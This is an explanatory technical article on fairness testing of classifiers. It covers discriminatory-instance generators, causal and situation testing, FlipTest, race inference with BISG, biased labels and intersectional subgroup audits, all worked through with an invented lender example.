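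The evaluation compared the tools on 14 combinations of data set and protected attribute, with up to 1,000 seeds and 1,000 local steps around each discriminatory instance found in the global phase. MAFT generated 5.58% more discriminatory instances than EIDIG and 7.92% more than ADF, but neither difference was statistically significant. It was about 16% slower than EIDIG. It found nearly 15 times as many instances as Aequitas, the older black-box tool, but was somewhat slower. MAFT's estimated gradient is evidently good enough, probably because the global search uses only its sign.

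*FairLint-DL* (2026) lists MAFT among the white-box tools, but MAFT uses only inputs and output probabilities. It needs the probabilities because, if the lender returned only "approve" or "refuse", small changes to the input would nearly always leave the answer unchanged, and nearly every estimated slope would be zero.

### Using causal relations between features

All these tools distinguish between unprotected features only by their gradients. Du and Chen think this wastes effort because some features interact with the protected attribute much more than others. In US census data, for example, age and marital status jointly affect a network's income predictions, while education acts more independently of age. Their framework, CausalFT, extends existing generators.

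CausalFT first learns a causal graph from the training data, in which an arrow runs from each feature to those it directly affects. It then picks the feature with the largest estimated causal effect among those the protected attribute points to. In a set of law school records with race as the protected attribute, that feature is the score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Its estimated effect is 4.75, and the next largest is 2.29.

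Suppose the protected attribute is age and the chosen feature is savings. An ordinary generator starts with two people who differ only in age. CausalFT lets them differ in savings too, holds each person's age and savings fixed, and has the generator vary everything else. This spreads the search over many combinations of age and savings, but it produces pairs that don't meet the definition of a discriminatory instance, since savings alone could explain the different outcomes. A repair step therefore looks in the test data for a real record that differs from one member of the pair only in age and gets a different decision. If it can't find one for either member, the pair doesn't count.

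Du and Chen tested CausalFT in 1,296 cases, combining eight data sets with two or three protected attributes each, six generators, four kinds of model and three measures. Each generator produced 10,000 different samples with and without CausalFT, and they repeated everything ten times. CausalFT gave a statistically significant improvement in 1,209 cases, or 93%. They also compared its causal ranking of features with one based on correlation. The causal ranking did better in 64% of cases and about equally well in most of the rest, often because both rankings had picked the same feature.

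The results for gender in the census data, with a five-layer network, give an idea of the sizes. BREAM is another black-box generator.

| Generator | Access to the model | Discriminatory share, alone | With CausalFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF | White-box | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| EIDIG | White-box | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| NeuronFair | White-box | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| SG | Black-box | 22.6% | 24.8% |
| ExpGA | Black-box | 26.7% | 24.9% |
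| BREAM | Black-box | 25.0% | 26.6% |

CausalFT generally worked best with NeuronFair, though the gains were modest, and here two of the generators did slightly worse with CausalFT than alone. On logistic regression the shares were much lower, between 15% and 18.5% for the generators alone. CausalFT added at most about 270 seconds of running time.

Although the method is called causal, the arrows in its graph don't always represent real causes. In the graph for the census data, age affects gender through marital status, but marital status doesn't determine a person's gender. Du and Chen checked that the graph stays much the same when they resample the data, but a stable graph can still be wrong. These errors may not matter much for guiding a search, since a wrong arrow only makes the generator search in a less useful place, but they would matter a great deal to someone who used the same graph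 for a counterfactual fairness test.

### Solving for a discriminatory instance

None of these searches can show that a classifier has no discriminatory instances. PyFair, from *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025), can sometimes show this because it expresses the question as arithmetic.

For the invented lender the arithmetic is easy. After multiplying the scores by 100, a purple applicant is refused when

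5 × income + 4 × savings + years ≤ 46

and a green one is approved when

5 × income + 4 × savings + years > 40

A solver given both conditions could return income 4, savings 5 and three years, which add up to 43. If the lender dropped the bonus for green applicants, the second condition would become "> 46". No total can be both at most 46 and more than 46, so the solver would find no solution, which would prove that swapping race never changes the decision.

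A neural network is harder because it doesn't follow one formula everywhere. A common type of neuron passes on positive numbers (on) and turns negative ones into zero (off). For any fixed set of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula, but every neuron can double the number of cases. PyFair works through the cases by concolic testing, which combines concrete and symbolic execution. It runs an actual input, records whether each neuron is on or off, reverses one of these conditions and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies the new list.

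Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network whose first input is protected. Starting from [0, 5], the solver returns [6, 5], which changes the output from 0 to 1, so [0, 5] is a discriminatory instance. This only tests one person at a time. To cover everyone, PyFair joins two copies of the network, gives them the same unprotected features and separate protected ones, and adds a final node that outputs 1 when their decisions differ. The original classifier has a discriminatory instance exactly when some input makes the double network output 1. In the example, the search starts with both protected inputs at 0 and the shared feature at 5, and on the seventh round it finds that [1, 2] and [0, 2] get different decisions.

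The researchers tried the single-person version on 25 networks and compared it with an earlier tool, Fairify. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) explains that Fairify also translates trained networks into solver problems. The new search found a discriminatory instance in 23 networks and Fairify in 19. Only the new search succeeded on five of the networks, and only Fairify succeeded on one. However, Fairify had a shorter time limit of 1,800 seconds per network, and the new search took longer than that on two of its five. The double network, which searches over several protected attributes together, succeeded on 15 of 17 networks.

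More importantly, both tools found discriminatory instances in four bank marketing networks whose bias Huang and colleagues had estimated at 0%. They had estimated each network's bias by changing the protected attribute in 100 rounds of 100 random inputs. The two results are consistent. If 10,000 random draws turn up nothing, the true share of discriminatory inputs is probably below 0.03%, but 0.03% of the 4.81 billion possible inputs in the census data would still be more than a million. Udeshi and colleagues write that a classifier is fair "with high probability" if Aequitas finds nothing, which is true only if "fair" means that discriminatory instances are rare.

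Retraining has the same limitation. One network's sampled bias fell from 9.33% to 2.61% after retraining on instances from ADF, and to between 1.00% and 1.24% with EIDIG, but PyFair still found a discriminatory instance in every retrained version.

Proofs that a classifier does not discriminate remain rare. To check that PyFair could produce them, Huang and colleagues took five networks and cut the connections from age, so that age could not affect the output. PyFair proved two of them fair, one in 40 seconds and the other just inside the 1,800-second limit, and ran out of time on the other three. The networks are small, and inspecting the missing connections would have been enough to show that they were fair. A proof also applies only to the mathematical version of the classifier given to the solver, which may differ slightly from the deployed program because computers round numbers.

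### What the count measures

Papers usually rank generators by the number of discriminatory instances they find, or by the share of generated inputs that are discriminatory. Neither measures how common such instances are in any population. In the invented lender, a local search that holds income at 4 and savings at 5 and tries every address value from 0 to 9 finds six discriminatory instances out of ten, or 60%. The share over all possible inputs is 12%. If all the lender's customers have an income of at least 7 and savings of at least 8, the share among customers is zero.

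Published figures are much higher for test generators than for random sampling. For race in the census data, the generators in Du and Chen's comparison reached between 22% and 38% on the five-layer network. Huang and colleagues used random sampling and put the bias of 12 census networks at between 0.8% and 2.5%. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap is probably because generators search for discriminatory cases.

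Du and Chen report that CausalFT improves group fairness measures. They calculate the statistical parity difference over the generated samples and count a larger difference as a better result for the generator. The difference is measured on generated samples, so a bank could not use it to estimate the gap between groups of its applicants.

Many of the instances are also near-copies. The six found in the toy example differ only in years at the address, so an engineer would probably learn no more from all six than from one. Tools normally remove exact duplicates, but these inputs are all different. The problem gets worse the more a search learns from its successes. Wang and colleagues found that Aequitas kept returning to paths it had already searched, which explains why it was fast but found so few distinct instances. Ma and colleagues group their seeds by the reasons for the model's decision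 and choose from each group, which should produce more varied failures. The number of such groups would be a better score than the number of instances, though it would depend on how the tester defines the groups.

### People who could not exist

A generated applicant may be impossible, and an engineer may reasonably ignore a failure that no customer could experience. Independent random draws can produce an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience. Swapping the protected attribute can also create a contradiction, as when a tester changes the sex to female in a record that describes someone as a husband. Chen and colleagues point out that most techniques count an input as a success whenever the swap changes the output, with no guarantee that the input is legitimate or natural.

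Test generators can avoid some unrealistic people by constraining the features. Huang and colleagues give the solver the permitted range of each feature and require that a person belong to exactly one category of, say, occupation. Du and Chen keep each feature within the values seen in training, so that age runs from 17 to 90. But rules for single features don't exclude an 18-year-old with 30 years' experience. To avoid such combinations, CausalFT relies on pairing generated people with real records, since a generated person who differs from a real one only in age should be fairly plausible.

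This pairing can't be as strict as the description suggests. The German credit data has 1,000 records, 300 of them for testing. If every pair contained one of those 300 and a twin who differed only in gender, there could be at most 600 discriminatory instances. The reported share of 33.1% for NeuronFair with CausalFT implies about 3,300, so most of them must lack a partner from the real data. With a rule that strict, a tester also wouldn't need a generator and could swap the gender in all 300 records.

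*Latent Imitator* (2023) presents LIMI, a tool that tries to generate test cases resembling real people. It uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other until one, the generator, can turn lists of random numbers into realistic records. LIMI works on these lists rather than the records. It estimates where the classifier's decision boundary falls among them, moves a random list to that boundary in one step, and tries two nearby candidates in case the estimate is slightly off. The generator then turns the candidates into records for the swap test.

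Applicants generated by LIMI should be more natural than ones assembled feature by feature. But the generating network can only imitate its training data, so it may do badly on small groups, for which it has few examples. The swap test can also make a realistic applicant unrealistic. If LIMI generates a man listed as a husband, changing only his sex produces a woman listed as a husband. Avoiding this would require also changing the features that go with sex, and the test would then no longer be a plain attribute swap.

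*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* found that practitioners rarely use these tools in everyday work. The concerns above may be part of the reason, though the paper puts more weight on gaps in knowledge and the lack of easy-to-use software.

### A confidence interval for the gap

An auditor can't tell from a list of failures whether the classifier as a whole treats similar people too differently. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) notes that instance generators typically report that violations exist without measuring the statistical significance of disparities between groups. Maity, Xue and colleagues had already combined a directed search with a statistical test for individual fairness in *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021).

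The method starts from a random sample of real people with known outcomes and a distance measure that defines who counts as similar. For each person, the auditor uses a gradient search to look for a similar person for whom the classifier has a higher loss, with a penalty for moving too far from the original person. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. The auditor then divides the loss after the search by the loss before it. A ratio of 1 means the search found no similar person whom the classifier treats worse.

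Let S be the average ratio over n people and V its standard deviation. The 95% confidence interval is

S ± 1.96 × V/√n

The classifier fails if the one-sided lower confidence limit, S − 1.645 × V/√n, is above a threshold. Maity and colleagues suggest 1.25, by analogy with the 80% rule (1/0.8 = 1.25). If S is 1.40 and V is 1.2, a sample of 400 people gives a lower limit of 1.30, so the classifier fails. With 100 people the limit is 1.20, so the auditor can't rule out that the classifier is within the threshold.

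They tried this on four income classifiers trained on census data that excluded race and gender, so the distance ignored differences in the other features that predict race or gender. The table shows the average lower limit over ten repetitions.

| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Lower limit of the loss ratio | Times it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
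| Features linked to race and gender removed | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Trained for group fairness | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Trained for individual fairness | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

The classifier trained for group fairness did worst, even though it had almost no gap between men and women in its average error rates.

The interval describes an average over people, not the worst case, and it covers only the gaps that the search finds. Stopping the search early misses some gaps and so lowers the test's statistical power, which is its probability of detecting unfairness that exists. The risk of failing a fair classifier still stays under control in large samples. Maity and colleagues recommend running the search for as long as the computing budget allows. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* describes a newer approach that targets the worst case directly, using extreme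 value theory, the statistics of rare and very large values.

The test also depends on a distance that is hard to choose. In a simulation with two features, Maity and colleagues made the distance ignore a direction 5 and then 10 degrees away from the correct one. The test still passed some fair classifiers but began to reject others that it would have passed with the correct distance. It also needs the model's gradients, so it suits a company's own auditors better than outsiders.

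## Proxies, missing group records and biased labels

Every search for discriminatory instances needs a protected attribute to swap. Lenders and employers often leave race and sex out of their software's inputs, and the search then cannot find any discriminatory instances.

Suppose a lender's program approves all 100 green applicants and refuses all 100 purple ones. Of the green applicants, 70 live in the north of the city and 30 in the south. Of the purple applicants, 30 live in the north and 70 in the south. The lender deletes race from the application form and trains a new program to imitate the old decisions using only postcodes. The new program can match the old decisions most closely by approving applicants from the north and refusing those from the south.

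| | Old program | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Green applicants approved | 100 | 70 |
| Purple applicants approved | 0 | 30 |
| Statistical parity difference | −100 points | −40 points |
| Decisions that change when the tester swaps race | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

The new program repeats 140 of the 200 old decisions, but its swap score is zero because the program never reads the field the tester changes. Adding work history or first language could make it match even more of the old decisions, and the swap score would still be zero.

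### Changing the correlated features too

To expose the new program, a tester has to compare purple applicants with green ones who also differ in other features. A causal model of the kind counterfactual fairness requires is one way to construct such pairs. In *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) simulated a bank that approves a loan when annual salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. The bank does not use gender as an input, but in the simulation being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average, which in turn lowers the balance by $4,500. Being a woman also directly lowers the balance by another $1,200.

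A woman with a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $24,000 has a total of $205,000, so the bank refuses her. On those averages, her male counterpart has a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $29,700, which gives him a total of $248,500, and he gets the loan. Of the 1,712 women in the simulation, the bank turned down 376 whose male counterparts it would have approved.

The pairs are only as good as the equations. Alvarez and Ruggieri wrote the equations themselves, so they knew them. For convenience, they also assume that no hidden factor affects two of the variables and that the causal links form no loops. They concede that a causal model of real data is an agreed view of the problem and cannot be checked against a ground truth.

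Situation testing does without equations by comparing real records. For a woman whom the bank refused, the tester finds the women and the men in the data who are most similar to her, and subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's. Suppose the bank refused 18 of the 30 most similar women and 12 of the 30 most similar men. The difference is 20 points. The margin of error, for a one-sided test at 95% confidence, is

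1.645 × √((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)/30)

or about 21 points, so the difference could just about be chance.

This method can miss the same discrimination as the swap test if proxies count towards similarity. In the simulated bank, a man with exactly the same salary and balance as a woman would always get the same answer. Situation testing with groups of 15 still flagged 55 women, but only because the nearest men were slightly richer, with an average salary of $96,182 against $94,372 for the nearest women. When Alvarez and Ruggieri looked instead for men similar to each woman's counterfactual, they flagged 288 women.

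A tester without a causal model can leave proxies out of the distance measure. In *From Laws to Algorithms*, Iritie and Lenders build on a method that learns a weight for each feature, so that people of the same group are close together if they had the same outcome and far apart if they didn't. A postcode that predicts the outcome only because it predicts race gets a weight of zero. The method would fail on the lender's new program because the postcode also decides the outcome within each race. It would get a large weight, and the tester would have to exclude it by hand. Iritie and Lenders also ignore neighbours beyond a set distance, so an unusual applicant may get no score. Situation testing therefore assumes that the data contain enough similar people from both groups, and that somebody can tell proxies from legitimate reasons.

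In *FlipTest*, Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019) pair off the two groups as wholes instead of matching people one at a time. They use optimal transport, the calculation behind the earthmover distance, to choose the pairing with the smallest total distance between partners. For the lender, 30 northern purple applicants pair with northern green ones, and 30 southern green applicants pair with southern purple ones. That leaves 40 southern purple applicants and 40 northern green ones, who have to pair with each other. In all 40 of these pairs, the green partner gets the loan and the purple partner doesn't. Black and colleagues use the term "flipset" for the people whose partners get a different decision.

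The FlipTest paper proves that, with an exact pairing, the flips in the two directions are equal in number if and only if the groups have equal approval rates, so the net count repeats what a group test already shows. FlipTest is more useful for finding people affected by errors that cancel out in the group totals. In one experiment with artificial data, a hiring model trained to equalise hiring rates evened them up by rewarding long hair, and hired 27% of men and 30% of women. Of 10,000 women, 715 were rejected while the men they were paired with were hired, and 1,215 were hired while the men were rejected. The rejected women in the first group tended to have short hair and more experience than the average woman.

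Those counts are approximate because Black and colleagues used a generative adversarial network to estimate the pairing, which is slow to compute exactly for large groups. With hiring rates of 27% and 30%, the exact net count would be about 300, not 500. Still, the results can be close to those of a causal model. On law school records, FlipTest found 835 flips and the causal model of Kusner and colleagues found 811, all in the same direction.

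FlipTest needs a distance but no causal equations, so it can't show that race caused a difference. It also treats every difference between the groups as possible discrimination. In another artificial example, a model rates people with two or more arrests as high risk, and one group has more arrests than the other. FlipTest pairs people with one arrest in the less-arrested group with people who have two to four in the other, and 2,572 of 10,000 people get a worse rating than their partners. Whether this is discrimination depends on whether arrests reflect crime or policing, which the pairing can't show.

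### Whether race can change while all else stays fixed

All these comparisons depend on the idea that a person could have had a different race or sex. Some statisticians object that nobody can assign a race to a person, so race can't be a cause in the way that a drug can. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) describes the long history of this view. This objection does little to weaken a swap test, which changes only what a program reads about a person.

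Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a more serious objection. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what it is to be a woman in a given society. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to departments that were hard to get into. A causal analyst draws one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission, and assumes that either could change without the other. If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, the analyst cannot change sex on its own. The objection applies to causal pairs as well as to plain swaps. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that a tester must say what race is before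 imagining it changed.

One response treats race as a "bundle of sticks", such as name, neighbourhood and skin colour, and tests them one at a time, without measuring the effect of race as a whole. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, argues that researchers can still measure that effect, because doing so doesn't require holding everything else equal. He gives the example of a prosecutor reading arrest files. A researcher can compare a black and a white suspect who were both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn, or can draw each suspect's neighbourhood from the places where people of that race are usually arrested. Both comparisons are well defined, since a white man arrested in Brownsville is unusual but still white. In a reanalysis of a campaign experiment, Leavitt found that Hispanic voters favoured a Hispanic candidate under the second comparison but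 not detectably under the first.

For the lender's new program, the all-else-equal effect of race is zero. If each applicant's postcode comes from the actual distribution for their race, the effect is 40 points. Leavitt's reply shows that both numbers are effects of race, but the 40 points are the same quantity as the statistical parity difference. The tester still has to argue about whether the lender should use postcodes. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) offers another response to the objection, using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which don't assume that anyone can change race separately from everything else.

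A swap score of zero is good evidence that a program ignores the race field, but the objection is a reason not to treat the score as evidence that race has no effect on who gets a loan.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

Situation testing, FlipTest and any group test require data on who belongs to which group, which a lender that has taken race off the form may not have. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) reports that US credit card and car loan companies at the time had to show that they didn't discriminate by race, but could ask for an applicant's race only on a voluntary basis, to check their own compliance.

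Regulators and companies have often filled the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from surname and address:

P(race | surname, address) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(address | race)

Suppose that 70% of people with a certain surname are purple and 30% are green, and that an applicant with that surname lives in a district that houses 1% of all purple people and 3% of all green people. Multiplying the surname and district figures gives 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for purple and 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 for green. Dividing 0.007 by the sum of the two results gives a 44% chance that the applicant is purple. This calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

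A tester can use these probabilities in two ways. The threshold method assigns people to a race if their probability of belonging to it is high enough, and drops everyone else. The weighted method counts this applicant as 0.44 of a purple person and 0.56 of a green one. Both methods can be badly wrong. The table uses the earlier example of the city where green people make up 70 of 100 northern applicants and 30 of 100 southern ones, with race inferred from address alone. The first two lenders come from Chen and colleagues, and the third reverses the second lender's preference.

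| Lender | True gap | Threshold method | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves the north, refuses the south | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Prefers the north, and favours purple applicants by 10 points in each area | 10 points | 46 points | 18.4 points |
| Prefers the north, and favours green applicants by 10 points in each area | 30 points | 54 points | 21.6 points |

The threshold method counts everybody in the north as green and everybody in the south as purple, so it mistakes the gap between areas for a gap between races. The weighted method goes wrong only when race matters within an area. For each group, its error in the approval rate is

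−E[Cov(member of the group, approved | address)] / P(member of the group)

With the third lender, the covariance between being green and being approved is 0.7 × 0.3 × 10 points, or 2.1 points, in each area. Half of all applicants are green, so the method understates the green approval rate by 2.1/0.5 = 4.2 points. It overstates the purple rate by the same amount, so the estimated gap is 21.6 points instead of 30. This error is dangerous in a fairness test because the lender treats purple applicants worse than their green neighbours and the method hides part of the difference. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes the weighted method as systematically understating gaps when errors in predicted race are related to the outcome. The method can also overstate gaps, as it does with the second lender.

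Chen and colleagues compared the methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. Using address alone, the threshold method overstated the racial gaps and the weighted method understated them. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement and raised the share of applicants with no assigned race from 6.5% to 63%. BISG estimates supported a $98 million fine against a car loan company, and critics said the method exaggerated the disparity.

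Someone testing a classifier has an advantage over someone testing human loan officers, because the model that predicts race can use every input that the classifier uses. When it does, race has no further connection with the decision, and the weighted method gives the right gap in large samples, which is why it works for the first lender. The tester still needs a sample with recorded race to build such a model.

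Inferring race from surnames also causes errors that fall mainly on women. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, used the records of more than 38 million voters in six US states that ask voters their race. A version of BISG that adds first names correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but only 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference comes from women who took the surname of a husband of another race. Old voter files in North Carolina contain earlier surnames, so Dasanaike could classify such women twice. The method correctly identified 10.9% of the Hispanic women from their current surnames and 50.6% from their earlier ones. For the Asian women, the figures were 13.5% and 40.1%.

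These errors bias an estimated gap if the misclassified women also have different outcomes. Dasanaike gives the bias as

m(1 − m)(aₒ − aₘ) / (m·aₘ + (1 − m)·aₒ) × δ

where m is the share of the group's women with such a surname, aₘ and aₒ are the average probabilities of the correct race for them and for the other women, and δ is the other women's average outcome minus theirs. In Dasanaike's data, m is 13.1% for Asian women. If aₘ is 0.1, aₒ is 0.6 and the women with a husband's surname have an approval rate 10 points higher than the others, the estimate for Asian women comes out about 1.1 points too low. That is small for a single approval rate, but it can be a large part of a small gap. BIRDiE, a newer method that uses the outcomes themselves to correct BISG estimates, nearly doubled the gap in party preference between Asian men and women. It assumes that surnames say nothing more about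 outcomes once race and address are known. Dropping the married surname removes much of the bias, at the cost of identifying fewer individuals correctly.

Real group records are better than any of these corrections, where the law allows them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. It does not give age and sex the same special protection, so tests on those are easier to run lawfully. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds an exception for high-risk systems, which include most software for hiring and credit scoring. Their providers may process data on ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and where synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. In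 November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, so a tester should check which text is in force.

### When the recorded outcome is biased

Equal opportunity and equalized odds treat the recorded outcome, or label, as the truth, so these error-rate tests can be unreliable even when records of race are perfect. Suppose a clinic has 100 green and 100 purple patients, and 20 in each group are seriously ill. All 20 of the ill green patients have high medical bills, but only 10 of the ill purple patients do, because the other 10 can't get appointments. A program that picks out exactly the patients with high bills makes no errors in either group if the label is high bills, but if the label is illness, it finds all the ill green patients and only half of the ill purple ones.

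In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer and co-authors (2019) describe a similar problem with a commercial program that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's medical costs as a stand-in for illness, and it predicted costs about equally well for black and white patients. But black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Obermeyer and co-authors estimated that removing the disparity would raise the black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. They could detect the problem because they had records of patients' illnesses as well as their costs.

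Testers often have no second measure of this kind. They can compare approval rates instead, as Iritie and Lenders also recommend when the labels may be biased. This comparison would have worked at the imaginary clinic, where the program picks 20 green patients and 10 purple ones, but it would mislead testers at a clinic where one group really was healthier.

Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, ask a narrower question: would one person's prediction change if a few training labels were different? Trying every possibility is hopeless, since there are about 2.74 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 labels from 10,000. They therefore rank the training records by their likely influence on the person's result. Half of the ranking comes from linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels,

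y = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

If a person's score is 0.54 and a training record has a weight of 0.05, changing that record's label from 1 to 0 lowers the score to 0.49 and reverses a decision with a cut-off of 0.5. A neural network isn't linear, so the other half of the ranking favours records that activate the same neurons as the person does. The method flips the top-ranked record's label, retrains the network and checks the person's prediction. If the prediction hasn't changed, the method flips more labels, up to about 0.1% of the training data.

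A tester can restrict the search to people who pass the swap test, and to training records from the same protected group with the same outcome. In the German credit data, changing a single label could reverse the prediction for 38 of 182 people. The method found all 38, while random choice found 17. On four larger data sets, with 200 people from each, it reversed between 9% and 22% of predictions. The highest figure was for US census data, where the limit was 28 of 27,132 labels. For seven people in that data set, the first label it tried was enough.

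These results show that many predictions are fragile, but not that they are unfair. The method doesn't check whether the labels it flips were wrong, and a clerical error could have the same effect as prejudice. Kim and colleagues also fixed the random numbers used in training, so some of the same predictions might change if someone retrained the network with different ones. A tester would learn more by comparing how often predictions reverse for women and for men, and by checking the records at the top of the ranking against the original files.

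## Why testing one attribute at a time misses combinations

Even with complete group records and reliable outcomes, a tester who looks at race and sex separately can miss severe discrimination. Kearns, Neel and colleagues give the example of a classifier that accepts only black men and white women in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), and use blue and green instead of the races in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). Suppose 400 people apply, 100 from each combination of colour and sex.

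| Accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Green | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Both colours | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The statistical parity difference is zero for race and zero for sex, yet the classifier rejects every blue woman and every green man. Equalized odds, which compares error rates, also holds if half of each subgroup would repay a loan, because the classifier then accepts 50% of the repayers and 50% of the defaulters in each race and each sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, though they stress that it can happen unintentionally.

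An attribute-swap test on race would expose this particular classifier, because every decision would change, but not a version that relied on proxies.

### The averaging argument

A group's acceptance rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by their sizes. If w is the share of women who are blue, then

rate for women = w × rate for blue women + (1 − w) × rate for green women

A group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates, so it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. The largest gap between subgroups is therefore at least as big as the gap on any single attribute. If a tester finds a 19-point gap between races, at least two subgroups must differ by 19 points or more.

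A gap of zero on each attribute doesn't show how much the subgroups differ. Suppose the four subgroups are of equal size and the rate is 50% for men, women, blue people and green people. Then the rate must be (50 + t)% for blue men and green women, and (50 − t)% for blue women and green men. Single-attribute tests can't narrow down t, which can be anything from −50 to 50.

Testing pairs of attributes can still miss discrimination against combinations of three. Suppose a classifier counts how many of the words "blue", "male" and "young" describe an applicant, and accepts those with an even count. It accepts old blue men and refuses young ones. If the eight subgroups defined by all three attributes are equal in size, it accepts 50% of blue men and 50% of every other subgroup defined by two attributes. Only a test on all three attributes reveals that it rejects everyone in four of the eight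 subgroups. Dwork and colleagues had already noted in 2011 that parity for a group does not imply parity for its subsets.

### How fast subgroups multiply

Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of complete combinations, so d attributes give 2^d combinations. A tester may also care about subgroups that leave some attributes open, such as blue women of any age. Each attribute then has three settings (yes, no or any), so there are 3^d − 1 subgroups, not counting the whole population.

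| Yes-or-no attributes | Single-attribute groups | Complete combinations | All subgroups | Average people per complete combination, from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 26 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 242 | 313 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,048 | 10 |

In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) point out that this growth can make it infeasible to study every subgroup separately, and that recent bias audits mostly ignore combinations of attributes.

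A tester has to decide beforehand which kinds of subgroup to test, for example all combinations of the protected attributes. The tester can't demand equal treatment for every possible set of people because, as Kearns and colleagues observe, any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong.

### Subgroup fairness

For a chosen collection of subgroups, Kearns and colleagues require that every subgroup g satisfy

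P(g) × |P(D = 1) − P(D = 1 | g)| ≤ γ

Here P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, D is the decision, where 1 means acceptance, and γ is a limit the tester sets. The part between the bars is the gap between the subgroup's acceptance rate and the overall rate. Blue women make up a quarter of the applicants, and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so they score 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Women as a whole score 0.5 × 0 = 0. A second version of the definition compares false positive rates, such as the rate at which the classifier accepts people who would default. An audit either passes the classifier or identifies a subgroup over the limit.

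With three attributes, a tester can check all 26 subgroups. With dozens of attributes, checking every subgroup would take too long, and Kearns and colleagues proved that no shortcut is likely to work in every case. Their proof turns auditing into the problem of predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone.

The example classifier accepts half of the applicants, so blind guessing is right half the time. Suppose the tester predicts "refused" for blue women and "accepted" for everyone else. This prediction is right for all 100 blue women and for 200 of the other 300 people, or 75% of the total. When a classifier accepts half of all applicants, the accuracy of such a prediction is always 50% plus twice the subgroup's score, here 2 × 0.125. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than guessing identifies a subgroup with a gap. Finding the worst-treated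 subgroup therefore amounts to finding the best predictor.

Learning theorists have long studied this task as weak agnostic learning. The learner must find a rule that beats guessing whenever some permitted rule beats guessing by a given margin, without assuming that any rule is perfect. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every population, even when the rules are as simple as "blue and female and over 40".

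The result is about the worst case, and a bank's data may be much easier to audit. Logistic regression and similar methods often find good predictors in practice, and a method that predicts decisions well on a data set can also audit the classifier there. But as with searches for discriminatory instances, finding nothing doesn't prove that the classifier is fair, and an audit that finds an unfairly treated subgroup may still miss a worse case.

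### The learner and the auditor

Kearns and colleagues also use audits to train fairer classifiers. They describe training as a game between a Learner, which wants few errors, and an Auditor, which looks for unfairly treated subgroups. The version in their experiments goes like this:

1. The Learner trains a classifier for accuracy.
2. The Auditor finds the subgroup with the highest score.
3. If that score is over the limit, the Learner trains another classifier, with a penalty for treating that subgroup differently.
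4. The Auditor examines the average behaviour of all the classifiers so far, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4, with the Learner taking account of every subgroup found along the way.

The final product picks one of the accumulated classifiers at random for each decision. In the blue and green example, the Learner might respond to a complaint about blue women by accepting only blue women and green men. This classifier and the earlier one, which accepted only blue men and green women, are each as unfair as possible, but tossing a coin between them gives everyone a 50% chance of acceptance, so the pair passes.

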